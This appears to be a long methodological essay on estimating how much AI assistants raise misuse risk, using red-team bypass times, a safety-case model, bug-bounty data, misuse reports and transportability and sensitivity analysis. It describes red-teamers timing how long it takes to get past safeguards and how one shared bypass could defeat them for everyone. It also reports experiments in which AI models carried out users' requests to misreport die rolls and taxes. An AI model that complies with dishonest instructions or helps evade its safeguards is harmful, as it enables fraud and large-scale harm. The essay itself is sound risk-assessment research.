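Red-teamers can measure how much work it takes to get harmful help from an AI system with safeguards, so a risk model doesn't have to rely on expert judgement at every step. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer could combine this measurement with expert estimates of how much work misusers would put up with. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Theirs concerns a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. They don't mention transportability, but their calculation has the form of a transport formula.

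### Turning red-team hours into risk

The developer gives red-teamers a set of harmful requests that experts have chosen to represent a path to harm. It records how many requests each person gets answered and how long this takes. During the main exercise, the developer adds time to a red-teamer's record whenever it would normally have banned their account, instead of banning it. A separate team measures how much time a person loses to a ban, and experts may add an allowance for illegal methods that red-teamers can't use.

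The calculation needs these quantities:

- a, the expected number of attempts, and D, the expected damage from a successful one
- f(t), the distribution of how long would-be misusers will spend on an attempt
- p₀(t), p₁(t) and p₂(t), the chance of success after time t with no AI assistant, an unprotected one and a safeguarded one
- Q, the number of harmful requests a person makes per month with an unprotected assistant
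- E(r), the time a person needs to get past the safeguards for r requests

With R₀ for the risk without the assistant and R₂ for the risk with the safeguarded one, the equations are:

uplift = R₂ − R₀

R₀ = aD ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

R₂ = aD ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

The last equation treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose r requests would take two months with an unprotected assistant, and safeguards add another month and a half. A person's chance of success after three and a half months is then the same as it would have been after two months without safeguards.

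The published equation for R₀ apparently contains p₁ in place of p₀ by mistake, because Clymer and colleagues describe R₀ as the risk without the assistant and define p₀ for calculating it. As printed, their equations would compare the safeguarded assistant with the unprotected one, so the uplift could never be positive.

The integrals average success rates over the misusers' persistence, just as the earlier formula averaged them over the misusers' skill. The success rates in that formula came from a trial, whereas here experts estimate p₀ directly and p₁ with the help of capability tests. Experts also estimate f(t), and only E(r) comes from the red team.

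In a hypothetical example, 50% of would-be misusers persist for one month, 30% for three months and 20% for six. An attempt has a 10% chance of success if it lasts long enough and no chance otherwise.

| Hypothetical assistant | Time an attempt needs | Misusers who persist that long | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 20% | 2% |
| Unprotected | 2 months | 50% | 5% |
| Safeguarded | 3.5 months | 20% | 2% |

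The unprotected assistant adds 3 percentage points to the success rate, and the safeguards eliminate this increase. But if the middle group persisted for four months instead of three, half of the misusers would persist long enough to get past the safeguards. The success rate with the safeguarded assistant would then be 5%, so it would add as much as the unprotected one, even though the red team's results would be the same.

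An analyst can't solve this by assuming, to be safe, that misusers are very persistent. If the middle group persisted for six months, half the misusers could finish without AI, and the uplift would be zero again.

The spread of red-team times matters as well as the average. Suppose the safeguards delay half of the people by half a month and the other half by two and a half months. The average delay is still a month and a half, but half of the original middle group could now finish within three months, so the success rate would be 3.5% and the uplift 1.5 points. Clymer and colleagues preserve the spread by keeping a separate curve for each red-teamer and combining the curves into a distribution.

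### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but that all of them can be made conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks, the minimum that counts as an attempt | A more capable assistant could make success quicker |
| 2. A fixed number of attempts happen each year, evenly spread | AI access could persuade more people to try |
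| 3. Attempts are independent | Misusers could share what they learn |
| 4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires | It could also make a successful attack more damaging |
| 5. People make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, but spend longer on them | They could take blocked questions elsewhere |
| 6. People want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more | Some people could make use of many more |

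Under Assumption 4, the time an attempt requires is the only mediator between AI access and harm. How long a person is willing to persist is an effect modifier, and the equations use the same f(t) with and without AI. But AI may change how long people persist. RAND's cyber trial raised the possibility that AI helps partly by keeping people motivated. If early answers from the assistant persuaded the middle group to continue for four months instead of three, the uplift would be 3 points, but experts who had correctly estimated people's persistence without AI would have predicted zero.

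Assumption 5 also matters in the example. If misusers could find the blocked answers elsewhere in one month, they wouldn't spend a month and a half getting past the safeguards. An attempt would then take three months, which the middle group could manage. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious users may turn to different AI models at different points in an operation. A red team that records the time needed to get every answer from one assistant could therefore overstate the delay.

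### Are red-teamers more capable than misusers?

Clymer and colleagues don't try to estimate misusers' own values of E(r), which are unknown. They argue that red-teamers are more competent on average than novice misusers, have competitive resources and are well motivated. If so, the safeguards should delay novices at least as long as they delay the red team, and using the red team's times would give an upper bound on risk rather than an estimate.

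There is a good case for this approach. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A developer can hire contractors who have defeated safeguards before, pay them bonuses and replace those who do much worse than the others. Red-teamers can also attempt the easiest requests first, while a misuser needs particular answers at particular times. A developer can do all this without collecting any data on misusers, which reweighting would require.

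However, the bound can fail even if red-teamers are faster on average. Suppose every red-teamer needs a month and a half to get past the safeguards, while 90% of novices need three months and 10% need half a month. Novices are slower on average, at 2.75 months, but the fastest tenth can finish an attempt in two and a half months. If speed is unrelated to persistence, a tenth of the middle group can now finish, and the uplift is 0.3 points instead of zero. The bound holds only if, at every point in time, the share of red-teamers who have got past the safeguards is at least as large as the share of novices who have. The same must be true when red-teamers are compared with only the most persistent novices, who might be quicker than the rest.

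Red teams are also small compared with the public. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an exercise run with HackerOne, a company that pays people to find security flaws. The organisers received 800 applications, invited 405 people, and estimate that 183 actively took part. These participants worked about 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours each.

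Suppose each of the 183 red-teamers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a weakness that defeats the safeguards for almost any request. The chance that at least one of them would find it is about 17%. If 10,000 members of the public then tried, each with only a tenth of a red-teamer's chance, the chance that at least one would find it is about 63%, because so many more people would be trying.

If one person finds a weakness in the safeguards and shares it, the time the safeguards add could fall almost to zero for everybody, which would return the success rate in the main example to 5%. That person needn't be a misuser.

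Clymer and colleagues recognise this problem, and the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also notes that more people will try to evade safeguards after a system's release. Their solution is to keep testing during deployment, give red-teamers access to whatever misusers could find, and correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation with illustrative figures, risk crossed the threshold three months after the safeguards failed completely. But the simulation assumes that the failure doesn't change the number of misuse attempts, which seems optimistic if the failure becomes public. The argument now depends on how quickly the developer notices and responds, as well as on the red team's skill.

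Time is another limitation. A month and a half of full-time work is about 240 hours, roughly nine times as long as the average participant spent in the HackerOne exercise. A developer estimating how many requests people could get answered after 240 hours would mostly be extrapolating. Clymer and colleagues recommend letting red-teamers work for months. This would help, but few people may want to do it.

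Motivation is harder to check than credentials. Clymer and colleagues warn that red-teamers can get bored and that shareholders in the company may not want to delay a release. They would exclude shareholders and pay for results. Goldstein and Sastry raise similar concerns about employees and ask whether confidentiality agreements deter outside testers from speaking publicly about risks. If red-teamers don't try hard, the times they record will be too long, and the supposed upper bound could be too low.

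The bound also applies only to novices. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to state which threat actors they have considered. This matters because contractors may not be more skilled than a state intelligence service. Testers and misusers can also overlap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had infiltrated and extorted.

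A bound can be valid but too loose to be useful. If red-teamers needed half a month and novices a month and a half, the red team's times would imply an uplift of 3 points when the true figure was zero. A developer might then needlessly delay a useful product, or tighten filters that also block legitimate researchers. Clymer and colleagues call this "crying wolf". Caution is also easy to apply in the wrong direction. Uplift is the difference between misusers' chances of success with and without AI, so experts who deliberately overstate the chances without AI will understate the uplift.

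### Who chooses to misuse an AI system?

The safety case uses experts' estimate of the number of attempts, a, and assumes that the assistant doesn't change it. But easier access to help might lead more people to try. In the main example, the safeguarded assistant doesn't raise anybody's chance of success, but if it raised the number of attempts from 100 to 150 a year, there would be three successes a year instead of two.

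Red teams, like uplift trials, can't show how often people choose misuse. Behavioural experiments can, if participants have a real opportunity to do something wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), participants earned between 1 cent for reporting a die roll of one and 6 cents for reporting a six, up to 60 cents over ten rolls.

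In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a simple computer program in one of three ways. In the second study, of 801 people, those offered the program could choose whether to use it, and about half did, regardless of how it worked. The table gives the approximate share of people who were honest in each study. Its last three rows count only those who delegated.

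| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | 95% |
| The participant gave the program a rule for each roll | 75% |
| The participant chose example data to train the program | 50% |
| The participant set a dial between accuracy and profit | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to spell out what they want. They counted any dial setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, which may help explain the last row. But their main findings also held when they analysed the size of the reported rolls.

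Most people give chatbots written instructions, so the third study is closer to ordinary use. Of 390 people who wrote instructions for both a human and an AI agent, about 25% reported asking for some cheating. Independent human raters put the share at 40%. There was no clear evidence that people requested more cheating from the AI than from humans.

The AI models complied with requests to cheat more often than people did. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them more for doing what the instruction-writer wanted. People carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task and a later task about tax. Across four AI models, the figure was about 95% for die rolls and 60% for tax. Of the warnings the researchers added, the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions.

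In the tax task, 695 participants earned money and had to declare it, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. On average, they intended an AI agent to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%. The difference was statistically significant but small.

### Carrying the experiments to the public

A chatbot's misuse rate depends on the share of people who make a harmful request and the share of those requests that the system carries out. Researchers can remeasure the second share for each new system by giving it the same instructions, as Köbis and colleagues did with their four models. This matters because those models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates may not apply to current ones. But people might reword a request after a refusal, which a fixed set of instructions wouldn't capture.

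The share of participants who ask for cheating has to be transported to the public. Köbis and colleagues sought samples that matched the American population on age, gender and ethnicity, which serves the same purpose as reweighting the results afterwards. But they recruited everybody through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 88% of people in the first two studies had a qualification beyond high school. In the tax study, they also removed 298 of the 993 recruits, 41 as likely bots and 257 for nonsensical instructions, mostly because they had misunderstood the task. Many members of the public presumably misunderstand tax too, so removing these people may have made the sample less representative.

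Correcting for education might not change much. Suppose 50% of people with such a qualification asked for cheating, compared with 40% of everyone else. Reducing the qualified share from 88% to 60% would lower the overall rate from 48.8% to 46%. By contrast, replacing written rules with a dial raised the share who cheated from about 25% to 85%. Knowing which interface people use may therefore be more useful for predicting what the public will do than knowing who they are.

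The overall cheating rate also depends on how many people delegate. If half of a population delegated with the dial and the rest reported for themselves as honestly as the control group, about 45% would cheat. If only a tenth delegated, about 13% would. Both figures assume that people who choose to delegate would cheat as often as the participants who delegated, whatever their share of the population. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites work by Cohn and colleagues, who found that dishonest people prefer to interact with machines. If few people delegate, those who do might therefore be unusually dishonest. The same paper's experiment found that delegation made people more cooperative in a different task, so even the direction of delegation's effect may differ between kinds of decision.

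Reweighting can't correct for differences in stakes. Everybody in the die-roll studies was deciding about cents, with permission from the researchers and no risk of punishment. Someone completing a real tax return could save far more money but could also be prosecuted. In a selection diagram, this difference is an arrow from S directly to the decision to cheat. Köbis and colleagues point out that die-roll results predict behaviour such as fare-dodging, and that the tax game has shown good validity for real tax compliance. These findings suggest that the tasks measure dishonesty. But the calculation needs a rate of cheating, and a task can give the wrong rate even if it correctly identifies who is more dishonest.

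To improve the estimate, researchers could vary the stakes and the chance of detection within an experiment, then compare its predictions with audited behaviour in a real service. This might work for expenses claims or minor fraud. It wouldn't give a rate for mass violence, because so few people attempt it that a sample of several hundred would almost certainly include none of them.

### Misuse reports as data on the target population

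Developers observe some real misusers. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Calculating a misuse rate from that figure would also require knowing how many networks went unnoticed and how many people used the systems.

The reports are better evidence of what misusers are like. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. The company's 2026 report covers state-sponsored groups, fraudsters and politically motivated individuals. But Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical, so analysts shouldn't use them to estimate how common each kind of misuser is.

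The largest set of cases is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts it banned, chosen because investigators knew enough about what the users had done. The sample also leaves out misuse that Anthropic did not detect.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much these filters could matter. In the earlier trial that measured skill, 60% of misusers were highly skilled and the uplift for misusers was 14 points. Suppose the developer detects 10% of high-skill misusers and 30% of the others. Only a third of detected misusers would then be highly skilled, and the transport formula would give 10 points. If investigators had adequate records for half of the detected high-skill cases but only a quarter of the others, half of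 the cases with adequate records would be high-skill, and the estimate would rise to 12.5 points. The errors from detection and record-keeping partly cancel here, but in other cases they could add up.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the user's threat profile, the AI model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score. They conclude that the people who get the most help from AI aren't necessarily the most skilled. If that were true of all misusers, an analyst might think it unnecessary to reweight testers by skill.

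The data don't support so strong a conclusion. The score measures how concerning a case is, not uplift, which a company can't measure from records of its own users. Selective detection could also distort the correlation in either direction. If a company notices people either because they are clumsy or because they do something alarming, the low-skill users in its files will include many who did little harm. The high-skill users will mostly be those who did something serious, which would make the correlation too strong. If the company instead notices skilled people mainly when they make mistakes, the correlation could be too weak.

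Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more users asking for help inside networks they had already entered. Detection alone could explain the whole rise if the likelihood of accounts with at least medium risk entering the data, relative to low-risk accounts, grew about 2.5-fold between the two halves. That is how much the odds of an account in the data having at least medium risk grew, from 0.50 to 1.28.

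A developer could estimate how many cases it misses by comparing separate sources. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company finds misuse through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Suppose the tools found 200 misusers and partners found 50, including ten the tools had also found. If the two sources were independent, the tools would have found about a fifth of all misusers, so there would be about 1,000. But both sources probably find the same conspicuous people, so the true number would be higher. Comparing the sources separately for skilled and unskilled misusers would show whether detection rates differ between the two groups.

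Account records might also improve the safety case's estimate of persistence, which experts would otherwise have to guess. But a ban ends the record, so a developer that bans somebody after three weeks learns only that the person would have persisted for at least that long. The person may also continue with another account or another company's system. An analyst who treated the date of the ban as the end of the attempt would underestimate misusers' persistence, and in the main example the difference between three months and four decided whether the safeguards worked.

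## What can be said when little is known about the misusers?

Records of banned accounts describe some misusers. For rarer and more serious harms, researchers may know only how often people succeeded before capable chatbots existed, or may know nothing. They can still calculate an answer in each case, but the less they know, the more the answer depends on assumptions they can't check with the trial's data.

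### Starting from the success rate without AI

In the main example, AI access raises the success rate from 8% to 16% among testers and from 14% to 28% among likely misusers. Suppose the researchers know from old cases that misusers succeed 14% of the time without AI, but know nothing about their skill and so can't reweight the testers. Doctors with a similar problem often take a measure of a treatment's effect from a trial and apply it to their own patient's risk without treatment. The result depends on which measure they assume is the same in both populations.

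| Measure assumed to be the same | Value in the hypothetical testers | Misusers' success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 8 points | 22% | 8 points |
| Ratio | 2 | 28% | 14 points |
| Odds ratio | 2.19 | 26.3% | 12.3 points |
| Share of would-be failures that AI turns into successes | 8.7% | 21.5% | 7.5 points |

For the last row, 92 of every 100 testers would fail without AI, and 8 of those 92 succeed with it. If the same share of the 86 misusers who would fail without AI succeed with it, there are 7.5 extra successes. Epidemiologists usually express this measure as the survival ratio, the failure rate with treatment divided by the failure rate without it.

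The choice can matter far more than it does here. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) discusses an Israeli study that reported a small rise in myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination, with the risk multiplied by 3.2. For a patient with a 1% risk without the vaccine, applying that ratio gives an increase of 2.2 percentage points, while applying the survival ratio from the same study gives an increase of less than 0.003 points.

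### Who succeeds only with AI?

Suppose AI access never makes a successful person fail. The 100 testers then consist of 8 who would succeed anyway, 8 who succeed only with AI and 84 who fail either way. Among 100 misusers, 14 would succeed anyway. Each measure amounts to a guess about how many of the other 86 succeed only with AI:

- The difference gives 8, as if the six additional successful misusers were people who would otherwise have failed with or without AI.
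- The share of failures gives 7.5, as if those six came proportionally from both groups of people who fail without AI.
- The ratio gives 14, as if the number who need AI rose in step with the number who don't.

The 14% doesn't show which guess is right. To choose between them, researchers need to know how AI access leads to success.

In *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, Cinelli and Pearl (2020) justify the share of failures with an imaginary trial of Russian roulette. In Los Angeles, 17.5% of players and 1% of non-players die during the trial, so the game kills a sixth of the people who would otherwise have lived. In New York, 5% die without playing. If the revolvers are the same, the game would kill a sixth of the other 95%, so 20.8% of players would die. An ordinary selection diagram would rule out this calculation because an arrow runs from S to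 death. Cinelli and Pearl can make it because they also assume that bad luck and ill health are unrelated and that either is enough to kill. AI access would work like this if it offered a separate route to success, such as a finished program that worked equally often for everybody.

The ratio carries over from one group to another when success requires several things and AI helps with one of them. Suppose everyone has a 40% chance of finding usable instructions without AI and an 80% chance with it, and that 12.5% of low-skill people and 50% of high-skill people can carry the instructions out. Success then rises from 5% to 10% in the low-skill group and from 20% to 40% in the high-skill group, as in the main example. Cinelli and Pearl's corresponding condition is that, among people who succeed with the treatment, the same share in both populations would have failed without it. In this example,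 that share is half.

Constant ratios occur in real data. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) uses figures on blood-pressure drugs, which multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 both in people with a 1.5% risk and in people with a 20% risk. The drugs therefore lowered the risk by 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 points in the second.

The difference is right only if AI adds the same number of percentage points whatever a person's chance of success without it. It's hard to think of a mechanism that would guarantee this for a yes-or-no outcome. But when success is rare, using the difference gives nearly the same result as assuming that AI provides a separate route to success, which is why the table's figures for the two are so close, at 22% and 21.5%.

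The difference also has a practical advantage. Colnet and colleagues prove that transporting it requires measuring only the effect modifiers that differ between the populations, whereas other measures generally require every differing trait that affects success. Ung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure*, make a related point. The assumption that AI adds as much for misusers as for testers with the same traits is weaker than the assumption that both groups succeed equally often, because the misusers could be better at the task with and without AI. The difference loses its advantage when it depends on the success rate without AI, as in the roulette example.

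No such mechanism supports the odds ratio. Huitfeldt and colleagues show that matching two populations on whatever determines how individuals respond equalizes their odds ratios only if it also equalizes every other effect measure, or if the treatment has no effect.

### Why a medical rule of thumb could mislead

Huitfeldt and colleagues generally favour the survival ratio for treatments that make an outcome more likely, as the biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed in 1958. Their reasoning is biological. Penicillin causes a severe allergic reaction in people with a particular susceptibility, and it does so separately from other causes of such a reaction. For the risk ratio to be constant instead, going without penicillin would have to protect some people from all those other causes, which is absurd.

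The equivalent claim about misuse is somewhat plausible. Somebody who lacks usable instructions may fail however much money, equipment and patience they have. Most serious attacks have several necessary steps, so AI may often help by removing one of several obstacles. In the main example, a researcher who followed the medical rule would estimate an uplift of 7.5 points when the correct figure is 14.

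Cinelli and Pearl recognise this limit to their method. When they apply it to vitamin A and child deaths, they warn that the share is no longer constant if children can also die of causes that the vitamin doesn't affect. Likewise, missing materials or an arrest could stop an attack whatever help AI provides.

The ratio also gives the wrong answer if skilled people are less likely to need AI's help. Suppose they find usable instructions 60% of the time without AI, so AI raises their success rate from 30% to 40%. Success rates then rise from 10% to 16% among testers and from 20% to 28% among misusers. Applying the testers' ratio of 1.6 to misusers predicts an uplift of 12 points, but the correct figure is 8. Using the testers' difference predicts 6 points, and using the share of their failures that AI turns into successes predicts 5.3, so both are too low.

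Assuming a constant ratio between success rates with and without AI also causes problems when the rate without AI is zero or high. If a group never succeeds without AI, the assumption implies that it never succeeds with AI either, even if AI gives its members their first real chance. If a group succeeds 60% of the time without AI, a ratio of 2 predicts an impossible success rate of 120%.

Two trials in groups with different success rates can show that an assumption is wrong. Suppose one trial recruits only low-skill people and another only high-skill people. Let c be the share of would-be failures that AI turns into successes, and h the share of would-be successes that AI spoils, perhaps by giving bad advice. If both shares are the same in the two groups, then:

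10 = 5(1 − h) + 95c

40 = 20(1 − h) + 80c

The solution is c = 0 and h = −1. A share can't be negative, so the assumption must be false. The ratio, by contrast, is 2 in both trials. Small trials could produce an impossible answer by chance, so researchers would need precise results before rejecting an assumption.

With only one trial, Cinelli and Pearl can calculate a range that allows for AI making some people fail who would have succeeded alone. At one extreme, this happens to nobody. At the other, all 8 testers who would have succeeded alone fail with AI, and 16 others succeed. In the main example, this puts misusers' success rate with AI between 15.0% and 21.5%. The correct rate, 28%, is outside the range because the calculation still assumes that c is the same in both populations, so a range that seems cautious because it is wide can still be wrong.

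### How far could a hidden trait move the estimate?

Suppose now that the researchers don't know misusers' success rate without AI either. They apply the testers' uplift unchanged but suspect that some unmeasured trait matters. Let q be the share of testers with the trait and q* the share of misusers with it. Let u₁ be the uplift among people with the trait and u₀ the uplift among everyone else. Then:

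uplift in testers = u₀ + q(u₁ − u₀)

uplift in misusers = u₀ + q*(u₁ − u₀)

error = (q* − q)(u₁ − u₀)

In the main example, the hidden trait is skill and the error is 0.4 × 15 = 6 points, the difference between 8 and 14. The error is zero if either gap is zero. *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers' needs* makes the same point about medical trials. If the researchers have already reweighted by other traits, the same calculation applies among people who match on those traits.

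This formula lets researchers report what it would take to change a decision. Suppose a developer would add safeguards if the uplift reached 10 points, and the estimate from the testers is 8. The decision would change if that estimate were at least 2 points too low for the likely misusers.

| Extra uplift among people with the hidden trait | How much more common the trait would have to be among misusers |
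|---|---|
| 5 points | 40 percentage points |
| 10 points | 20 percentage points |
| 15 points | 13 percentage points |
| 20 points | 10 percentage points |

Somebody who knows about extremist groups can say whether persistence is likely to be 20 percentage points more common among their members than among students, even if they have no opinion about transport formulas. Several hidden traits could also matter at once, and the errors from leaving them out might add up or cancel out.

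If the trial measured the trait and only the data on misusers are missing, researchers already know one of the two gaps, the difference in uplift between people with and without the trait. Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018) handle this case in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* by trying a range of values for the trait in the target population. In the skill example, the uplift among misusers is 5 + 15q* points, where q* is the share of misusers who are highly skilled. If that share is between 30% and 90%, the uplift is between 9.5 and 18.5 points. This is a good reason to measure testers thoroughly even when nobody can measure misusers.

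If nobody has measured the trait anywhere, the analyst has to vary both gaps. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, puts them on a scale that works for any kind of trait. After reweighting by measured traits, each tester has a weight, but the correct weights would also reflect the hidden trait. Let R² be the share of the variation in the correct weights that comes from the hidden trait, and ρ the correlation between the errors in the weights and the testers' individual gains from AI. Then:

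error = ρ × √(R² / (1 − R²) × variance of the weights × variance of the gains)

The robustness value is the level R² and ρ² would both have to reach to reduce the estimated effect to zero. In the main example, after reweighting by skill, the weights have a variance of 1. If AI never turns a success into a failure, each tester gains either one success or none, so the variance of the gains is 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.074. The robustness value for the 14-point estimate is then about 40%.

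In a misuse study, the greater worry is usually that the estimate is too low, so zero is rarely the figure that matters. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) defines a similar value for an error of any chosen size. By Huang's formula, R² and ρ² would both need to reach about 20% to raise the estimate from 14 points to 20.

But a more modest trait could do the same. Suppose persistence is unrelated to skill, but differs as much between the populations and matters as much for uplift. Leaving it out would produce an error of 6 points (0.4 × 15), so the correct uplift would be 20. In Huang's terms, persistence would account for 67% of the variation in the correct weights but only 2.4% of the variation in individual gains. Someone who felt sure that no hidden trait could explain 20% of the variation in gains would therefore be wrong to dismiss persistence.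 This is a particular danger for misuse studies because some traits may separate testers from misusers almost completely.

### Comparing hidden traits with measured ones

Few people have an intuition for shares of variation, so researchers often compare the hidden trait with measured ones, which is called benchmarking. *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) reports a robustness value of 47% in an application to child-health research, but a hidden trait 2.35 times as strong as the mother's education would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. The comparison with education is easier to judge, and it also accounts for chance.

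Benchmarking a hidden trait against measured ones works only if the measured traits are important. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) warns that a result can look robust merely because none of the measured variables explains much, and it proposes no cut-off for a safe value. The uplift trials could easily have this problem. In the 2025 laboratory trial, biology experience barely predicted success in cell culture, so learning that a hidden trait would have to be five times as important as biology experience to overturn a result would offer little reassurance.

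*A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model* (2025) criticizes several earlier methods for having too many sensitivity parameters or ones that are hard to interpret. For a single yes-or-no trait, multiplying the two gaps avoids much of this difficulty. All these methods calculate the consequences a hidden trait would have, but none can show from the trial's data whether one exists.

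### When some misusers resemble no tester

If overlap fails, a group of misusers has no counterpart in the trial. Suppose this is true of 10% of misusers, perhaps because they have professional experience that the trial's rules excluded. The other 90% have a transported uplift of 14 points. Writing u for the unknown uplift in the unmatched group:

total uplift = 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × u

If AI never reduces anyone's chances, u lies between 0 and 100 points, so the total lies between 12.6 and 22.6 points. If AI can reduce them, u could be as low as −100 points, so the lower limit falls to 2.6 points.

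Additional facts narrow the range. If 40% of the unmatched group would succeed without AI, AI access can raise their success rate by at most 60 points, and the upper limit falls to 18.6. An analyst might also argue that nobody in this group would gain more than 40 points, twice the gain of the high-skill testers. Readers who accept that argument could lower the upper limit to 16.6.

The range widens in proportion to the share of misusers who resemble no tester. If that share were half, the total could be anywhere from 7 to 57 points, which is too wide a range to settle most decisions. Researchers therefore need to estimate the share, even if they cannot estimate how those misusers would perform.

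Statisticians have standard remedies for poor overlap, such as dropping people with no counterpart or giving more weight to the region where the populations resemble each other. Barnard and colleagues object that these remedies estimate the effect in a different population. In this example, dropping the unmatched misusers gives an estimate of 14 points that leaves out the professionals. Barnard and colleagues' own method continues to match the original target on some traits and relaxes the match on others. Its estimate is still correct if the matched traits include every effect modifier. The method would therefore help if testers and misusers lived in different countries and location didn't affect uplift, but it wouldn't help with differences in professional experience, which probably does affect uplift.

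### Intent

Real intent to cause harm is a more serious failure of overlap, because every misuser has it and presumably no consenting tester does. No one in the target population then has a match among the testers. If 14% of misusers succeed without AI, the uplift could be anything from zero to 86 percentage points, however many testers took part.

Pearl and Bareinboim observe that people who apply a study's results elsewhere usually consider the two settings similar enough. For misuse, researchers have to say how testers and misusers are similar. They could assume that intent affects success only through things that testers can share, such as hours worked, money spent and willingness to start again after failing. Intent would then make no further difference to uplift among people who match on those things.

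The formula for a hidden trait gives the size of the error if this assumption is wrong. All misusers have the intent and no testers do, so the gap in prevalence is 100 percentage points and the error equals the whole difference that intent makes to uplift. If intent raises uplift by 5 points among otherwise similar people, an estimate of 14 points should be 19. But intent might make people work harder with or without AI, which could raise both success rates by the same amount and leave uplift unchanged.

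Researchers can test part of the assumption by randomly assigning testers to different bonuses as well as to AI access. If uplift were similar at every bonus, financial motivation would probably matter little, but if it rose steeply with the bonus, applying results from ordinary testers to misusers would be hard to defend. Researchers could also study people who spend months pursuing a harmless goal of their own, since a hobbyist may be more committed than someone paid by the hour. Neither design reproduces secrecy, hatred or fear of arrest, so the analyst still has to choose a range for the remaining difference between testers and misusers.

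### Asking experts who the misusers are

When no data on misusers exist, researchers can ask experts to estimate P*(z), for example the share of likely misusers who are highly skilled. Experts in terrorism or organised crime can do this without knowing anything about AI. Asking for P*(z) also keeps their judgement about who misusers are separate from the trial's evidence about how much AI helps each kind of person.

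An expert should give a distribution, because a single number hides how unsure they are. Suppose the experts' combined estimate of the highly skilled share has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The analyst can carry this uncertainty through to the uplift by simulation:

1. Draw a value for the highly skilled share from the experts' distribution.
2. Draw a success rate for each skill level, with and without AI, from the range of values that the trial supports.
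3. Calculate the uplift, using the same highly skilled share for both success rates.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the spread of the results.

With the 100 testers in the main example, the results would have a mean of 14 points and a standard deviation of about 13. Nearly all of that spread comes from the trial's small size. With 10,000 testers, the standard deviation would be about 2.6 points, and the experts' uncertainty would account for about three-quarters of the variance. Adding even more testers would barely improve the estimate, but better information about misusers would help.

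It is easy to get the third step wrong by drawing one share for the success rate with AI and another for the rate without it. The simulation then compares two different populations, and the experts' uncertainty would add about 5 points to the standard deviation instead of about 2. If several traits matter, the analyst also has to draw them jointly, because skilled people may be more likely to have money.

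When experts disagree about the misusers, analysts should report the estimate from each expert's view instead of only the average. If one expert thinks 30% of misusers are highly skilled and another thinks 90%, the estimates are 9.5 and 18.5 points, and neither expert would defend the average of 14. Showing both estimates also lets readers see that the experts disagree about the misusers, not the AI system.

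Simulation can also make guesswork look like measurement. Cinelli and Pearl show this with the roulette example by dropping the assumption that the game never saves anybody and starting with equal belief in every possible value. The results still spread across the range from 16.8% to 20.8%, whether they simulate a sample of 100 or 10,000, because the data can't narrow it further. Within that range, the shape of the results depends partly on the starting beliefs. They suggest reporting the range alongside the simulated distribution. An expert's guess about the effect of intent has the same problem, because no amount of trial data would correct it.

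### Worst cases and best estimates

A range can settle a decision without a best estimate. If a developer would add safeguards at an uplift of 10 points or more, the range from 12.6 to 22.6 is enough to justify them. If the threshold were 25 points, the same range would show that they weren't needed. A threshold of 15 points falls inside the range, so the range alone couldn't settle the decision.

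A rule of using the upper limit whenever the harm is severe can't distinguish between AI systems. Once an analyst allows intent to have any effect at all, the upper limit is 86 points for every system in the example, including one that is no better than a search engine. The rule would forbid every system or, more likely, people would ignore it.

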